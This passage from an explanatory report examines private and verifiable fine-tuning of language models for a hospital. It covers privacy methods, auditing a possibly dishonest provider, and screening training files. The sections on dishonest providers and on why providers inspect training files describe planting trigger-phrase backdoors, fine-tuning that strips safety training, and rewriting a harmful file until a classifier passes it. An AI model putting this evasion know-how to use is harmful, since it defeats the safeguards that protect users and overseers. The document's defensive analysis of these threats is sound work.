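However, redaction software misses some names, and the rest of the text can identify a patient without them. A note about a retired ferry pilot who had a heart transplant in March may describe only one man, whose name anyone could find in a local newspaper. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) cites such linkage attacks on public datasets as one reason for wanting stronger guarantees. Ramesh and colleagues also call simple anonymization insufficient. Direct measurements of how much redaction reduces leakage from tuned models are hard to find, so the hospital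 can't quantify the remaining risk.

DP puts a numerical limit on how much any one note can affect the model, but it misses things that redaction catches. If 50 notes contain the door code of the medicine store, the model can learn the code, because removing any one note would change the model little. DP also doesn't hide facts about a group. If the model reveals that most patients of a certain clinic have HIV, that exposes anyone known to go there, whether or not their own note was in the training file.

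The hospital can do both. Redaction would take out the door code, and DP would limit what the model remembers about the ferry pilot.

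## Checking the provider's work and screening the customer's data

A provider that promises differential privacy can secretly leave out the noise, and most secure fine-tuning protocols also rely on the provider to follow them. Customers, in turn, can use fine-tuning to undo a model's safety training, and a provider that can't read the training file can't check it for such attempts.

### What a dishonest provider could do

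The simplest way for a provider to cheat is to do less work than the customer paid for. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays for three epochs over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained for one epoch on 50,000. That model would pass a quick test but do worse on unusual cases. The provider could also tune a cheaper base model than the one it bills for, or answer queries with the untuned model. A dishonest employee could add training examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, then delete them from the file.

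Whether a secure protocol prevents this depends on who does the arithmetic. In VeilTune, the MPC protocol, the hospital's own machine takes part in every step, so the provider can't drop an epoch unnoticed. Under homomorphic encryption the provider works alone, so the hospital has no such check.

Taking part in every step doesn't protect the hospital from false messages, though. Take the earlier multiplication of two secrets, 7 and 5, with the triple 3, 4 and 12. Honest parties open 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1, and end up with shares of 35. Suppose the provider adds a million to its half of the first opened number (and that arithmetic wraps around at something much larger than 100). Both parties now work with 1,000,004, and the product becomes

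12 + 4 × 1,000,004 + 3 × 1 + 1,000,004 × 1 = 5,000,035

This is the correct 35 plus a million times the hospital's secret 5. If the protocol shows the provider this product, the provider can work out the 5. VeilTune reveals only the finished adapter, but many such products go into it. The optimizer's rescaling would garble a crude attempt to extract the secret from the adapter. VeilTune's proof doesn't rule out a more sophisticated attempt, because it covers only parties that follow the protocol.

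### AFTUNE: keep records, check a few

Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, lets the provider read the data and concentrates on whether it did the work. Training runs on ordinary GPUs, and the provider keeps records that the customer can check afterwards:

1. Before any customer signs up, the provider publishes a hash of its base model. This commits it to those exact weights without revealing them.
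2. The hospital hashes its own notes and billing codes and agrees the training settings with the provider.
3. The provider divides the job into blocks, each covering, say, four of the model's layers over eight training steps. It saves the numbers that cross the edges of each block: the hidden states and gradients at every step, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end. It sends the hospital hashes of all of these.
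4. When training is over, the hospital chooses some blocks. A TEE on the provider's side loads each one, checks the saved numbers against the hashes, and repeats the computation.
5. The TEE reports whether the results match. The secret weights never leave it.

Although the provider computes the hashes in step 3 itself, a false number must conflict with an honest computation somewhere. This is because each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, and the chain ends at the published base model and the hospital's own file, neither of which the provider can alter.

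The blocks also reduce the memory needed for checking. The TEE in the tests had 16 gigabytes, too little to train a large language model but enough for a few layers at a time.

The hospital can check a random sample of the provider's work instead of all of it. Tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 notes for three epochs, in batches of 16, would produce about 96 blocks. If the provider skipped the last epoch, about 32 of them would be fake, and checking ten at random would expose the fraud 99% of the time. If the provider tampered with only one block, ten random checks would find that block about 10% of the time.

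A provider that replaces training examples is easier to catch if the hospital checks the blocks that receive the input text. Jin and colleagues calculated the odds of catching a provider that had replaced a tenth of the examples. Checking a random 20% of all blocks gave a 36% chance, while checking 10%, all taken from the input blocks, gave 98%, though this meant checking about 13 of the 16 input blocks. The hospital should also wait until training ends to check, because earlier checks show the provider how often and where it checks.

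For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the recording made full fine-tuning take 11% to 36% longer and LoRA 13% to 17% longer. Checking one block of a LoRA run took 34 to 41 seconds. The records take up about 115 gigabytes for 2,048 examples with the smaller model.

Those records are themselves a privacy problem, because AFTUNE stores some of the hidden states and gradients that an ordinary job would overwrite. Storing them gives the customer better evidence that the provider did the training, but it also leaves the provider with more of the customer's data.

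Jin and colleagues leave attacks on the TEE out of scope, but a provider with a stolen attestation key could forge the verdict. The published hash also does not show whether the developer rigged the base model.

Processors round slightly differently, so the TEE has to accept small mismatches, which also leaves some room for cheating. This seems harmless for training, because the changes needed to plant a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. For checking the finished model's answers, 16-bit arithmetic was too coarse, because the tolerated error was sometimes as large as a deliberate change that altered the model's answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits.

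A customer can also use vTune, a much simpler test that plants a harmless trigger in the training data and checks whether the finished model reacts to it. According to Jin and colleagues, it catches only a provider that skipped the training altogether.

### Proving the training mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince the hospital, without a trusted chip, that a calculation is correct while keeping the secret numbers in it, such as the provider's base weights, hidden.

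These proofs use the fact that two different polynomials agree at only a few points. For example, the lines y = x + 3 and y = 2x + 1 meet only at x = 2. If someone commits to the first line but claims it is the second, a checker who asks for its value at a point chosen at random from a billion will almost certainly catch them. A proof of training treats the model's tables of numbers as polynomials with many more terms, and the random points come from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities. Softmax isn't a polynomial, so the provider shows that its inputs and outputs match entries in public tables.

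*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves complete LoRA steps, including the backward pass and the update, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proof for a single training example on one A100 GPU took 122 seconds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 249 seconds with the 13-billion-parameter OPT. Committing to the numbers beforehand took another 156 and 554 seconds, respectively. The customer can check a proof in under four seconds.

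At those speeds, one epoch over the hospital's 500 notes would take about 39 hours with the smaller model and more than four and a half days with the larger, which is slow but no longer unreasonable. Kaizen, a proof system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes per training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. LoRA helps because training changes only the small adapter.

Verifying a whole run also requires joining the proofs of its steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes folding them into one certificate. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) tie the proof to a commitment to the dataset, which would stop the provider from swapping the file unnoticed. Training is often random, as Allen and colleagues point out, so the customer and provider would have to agree in advance on details like the order of the notes.

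The term "zero-knowledge" can mislead a customer in hosted fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues' proofs hide the training data from whoever checks them, but here the checker is the hospital, which already has the notes. The provider needs the notes to make the proof. MPC with honest-but-curious parties hides the notes from the provider but doesn't verify that the provider did the training correctly.

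Proving how good a fine-tuned model is takes less effort than proving how the provider trained it. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished model before the customer chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's loss on those texts. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, the proof would take an estimated 131 seconds. The estimate comes from adding up separately timed operations on artificial numbers. Committing to the weights would take roughly another half hour, once per model.

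The hospital can already score the model on held-back notes itself, but the proof also assures it that the score belongs to one fixed model. Without the proof, a provider could use a good model for the test and then serve one that is cheaper to run. Even with it, the provider would also have to prove that later answers came from the same model, and the hospital still wouldn't know whether the provider had used all 500 notes for fine-tuning.

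The trainer can also prove that it clipped each example's gradient and added the noise it promised for differential privacy. These proofs are discouragingly slow. Liang and colleagues cite about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and a rank-16 adapter has more weights than that for a single matrix.

### MPC that catches cheating

MPC protocols secure against malicious parties provide both confidentiality and correctness. They usually do this by attaching a tag to every secret. For example, suppose arithmetic is modulo 101, and the dealer picks the key 13 and gives each party only a share of it. The parties then hold shares of the secret 7 and shares of its tag, 13 × 7 = 91.

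If the provider adds 1 to its share of the secret, the 7 becomes 8, and the tag should become 104, which wraps to 3. To make the tag match, the provider would have to add the key, 13, to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know the key and has one chance in 101 of guessing it. Real systems use keys long enough to make guessing hopeless, and the parties check the tags before they open the final result. This check would catch the trick of adding a million.

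Tags double the number of shares each party has to store and compute on. Systems that wrap around at a power of two, as VeilTune does, also need longer shares for the tags to be secure, typically 128 bits instead of 64. This roughly doubles the traffic for a multiplication. The triples need tags too, and preparing them without a trusted dealer usually takes the most resources. VeilTune would also lose its low-overhead local truncation, because a party that drops digits from its share of a number can't work out the matching change to the tag.

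No one seems to have published timings for fine-tuning a language model this way. If the running time and traffic were double VeilTune's, its run on 32 film-review sentences would take about five hours and eight terabytes of traffic per party, and the real figures would probably be higher.

Even this kind of security doesn't restrict what the parties put in, including the customer's training file.

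### Why providers inspect training files

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a fairly small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews. The tuned model gave unsafe answers to 35% of a set of harmful requests when 5% of the examples were harmful, and to 51% when 10% were. Its accuracy on film reviews was about 94% in both cases, so the ordinary test scores did not reveal the loss of safety.

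Providers therefore check both the training data and the finished model. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, automatic filters scan the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the job fails if they find too much. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks its release if too many answers are harmful, keeping only a record of whether the model passed. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test of the finished model in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark.

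Other defences change the training itself. In Yi and colleagues' method, called gradient surgery, the provider keeps 100 examples of safe behaviour. At each step it computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from the safety examples. If their dot product is negative, the customer's update would push the model away from safety, and the provider removes the part that does so:

g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe

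If the customer's gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 2), their dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The provider then adds the safety gradient and updates the model. This method kept the rate of unsafe answers between 3.3% and 4.4%, even when a quarter of the file was harmful, and reduced accuracy by less than a point. Mixing safety examples into the file worked when the share of harmful data was low, but the rate of unsafe answers rose to 37.5% at the highest share.

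Gradient surgery requires the provider to run the training and see the customer's gradient. In MPC, the parties could instead do the surgery on shares of the gradient. This would add fairly little overhead, since it needs little more than two dot products, a comparison and a division. Computing the safety gradient would add much more, because it takes a second pass through the model at every step, which could nearly double the traffic. In Zama's encrypted protocol, the customer holds the adapter and applies the updates itself, so the provider cannot enforce the surgery.

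The conflict between privacy and screening matters less for open-weight models. Anyone can tune one on rented GPUs without a provider's permission, so a provider that refuses to tune it privately prevents little misuse. VeilTune and Zama's protocol both require a public base model. The conflict matters much more for a strong model with secret weights, which a customer can tune only through its developer. TEEs and the fully homomorphic schemes are meant to make private tuning of such models possible.

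### Screening text that the provider's staff can't read

For ordinary queries, OpenAI has built a compromise called Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It resembles Anthropic's system for scanning conversations that the customer stores. According to that preview, the text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems scan it for misuse that shows up only across related requests. OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity but not the text, while the customer gets the full alert. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant conversations. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for human review.

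The scanning systems still have to read the text, so customers rely on OpenAI's software to keep it from OpenAI's staff. This is a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic protocol provides, but much stronger than the ordinary terms.

According to OpenAI's list of eligible services, neither the fine-tuning endpoint nor the file-upload endpoint qualifies for Private Safety Processing.

An equivalent for training files is easiest to imagine in a TEE. The approved program would decrypt the notes, run an agreed classifier over them, and start training only if the file passed. It could send the provider only a yes or no, since even the flagged category can reveal something about the data. A self-harm alert, for example, would suggest that a hospital's file came from its psychiatric ward.

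The hospital and the provider would have trouble agreeing on the classifier. If the hospital can inspect it, so can an abuser, who can rewrite a harmful file until it passes. If the provider keeps it secret, the hospital can't tell whether it also detects commercially useful facts. An independent auditor could inspect it for both of them, but they would then have to trust the auditor.

Screening mistakes are also harder to correct when nobody at the provider can read the file. Discharge notes describe assaults and suicide attempts, so a filter for violence and self-harm could easily reject them. Customers already complain about rejections of readable data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe without explaining why, although its own moderation model had flagged none of the entries. That is one person's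 account, but a hospital with a hidden file would have even less information about why it was rejected.

In MPC, the classifier must also run on shares, and screening long notes would add substantial traffic at the rate SecP-Tuning needed for a forward pass. With homomorphic encryption, the provider can run the classifier on the encrypted notes, but only the customer can decrypt the result. A dishonest customer could falsely report that the file had passed, unless the protocol required the customer to prove it had decrypted the result correctly.

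The provider can test the finished model without reading the customer's file. In VeilTune the provider receives the adapter and can test it as much as it likes. If the customer holds the adapter, a proof like Liang and colleagues' could work in the other direction, with the customer committing to the adapter and then proving how the model scores on safety prompts that the provider picks afterwards. But tests find only the problems someone thought to test for, so a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase would pass. Private Safety Processing can raise an alert after the fact, and OpenAI can then cut off the account. A provider can't cut off access to an adapter for an open-weight model once the customer has downloaded it, so the tests have to come before the download.

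Providers can also restrict who may tune their models, as Microsoft does with GPT-5. OpenAI has closed its service to new organizations, which has a similar effect, although it didn't mention misuse in its notice. Vetting is easier for a hospital than for a two-person start-up, and it doesn't stop an approved customer's dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login.

Vetting would work better if the provider also kept a hash of each hidden training file. If a tuned model later caused harm, the provider could ask the customer for the file and check it against the hash. An honest hospital would have to show its notes to an investigator only if something went wrong.
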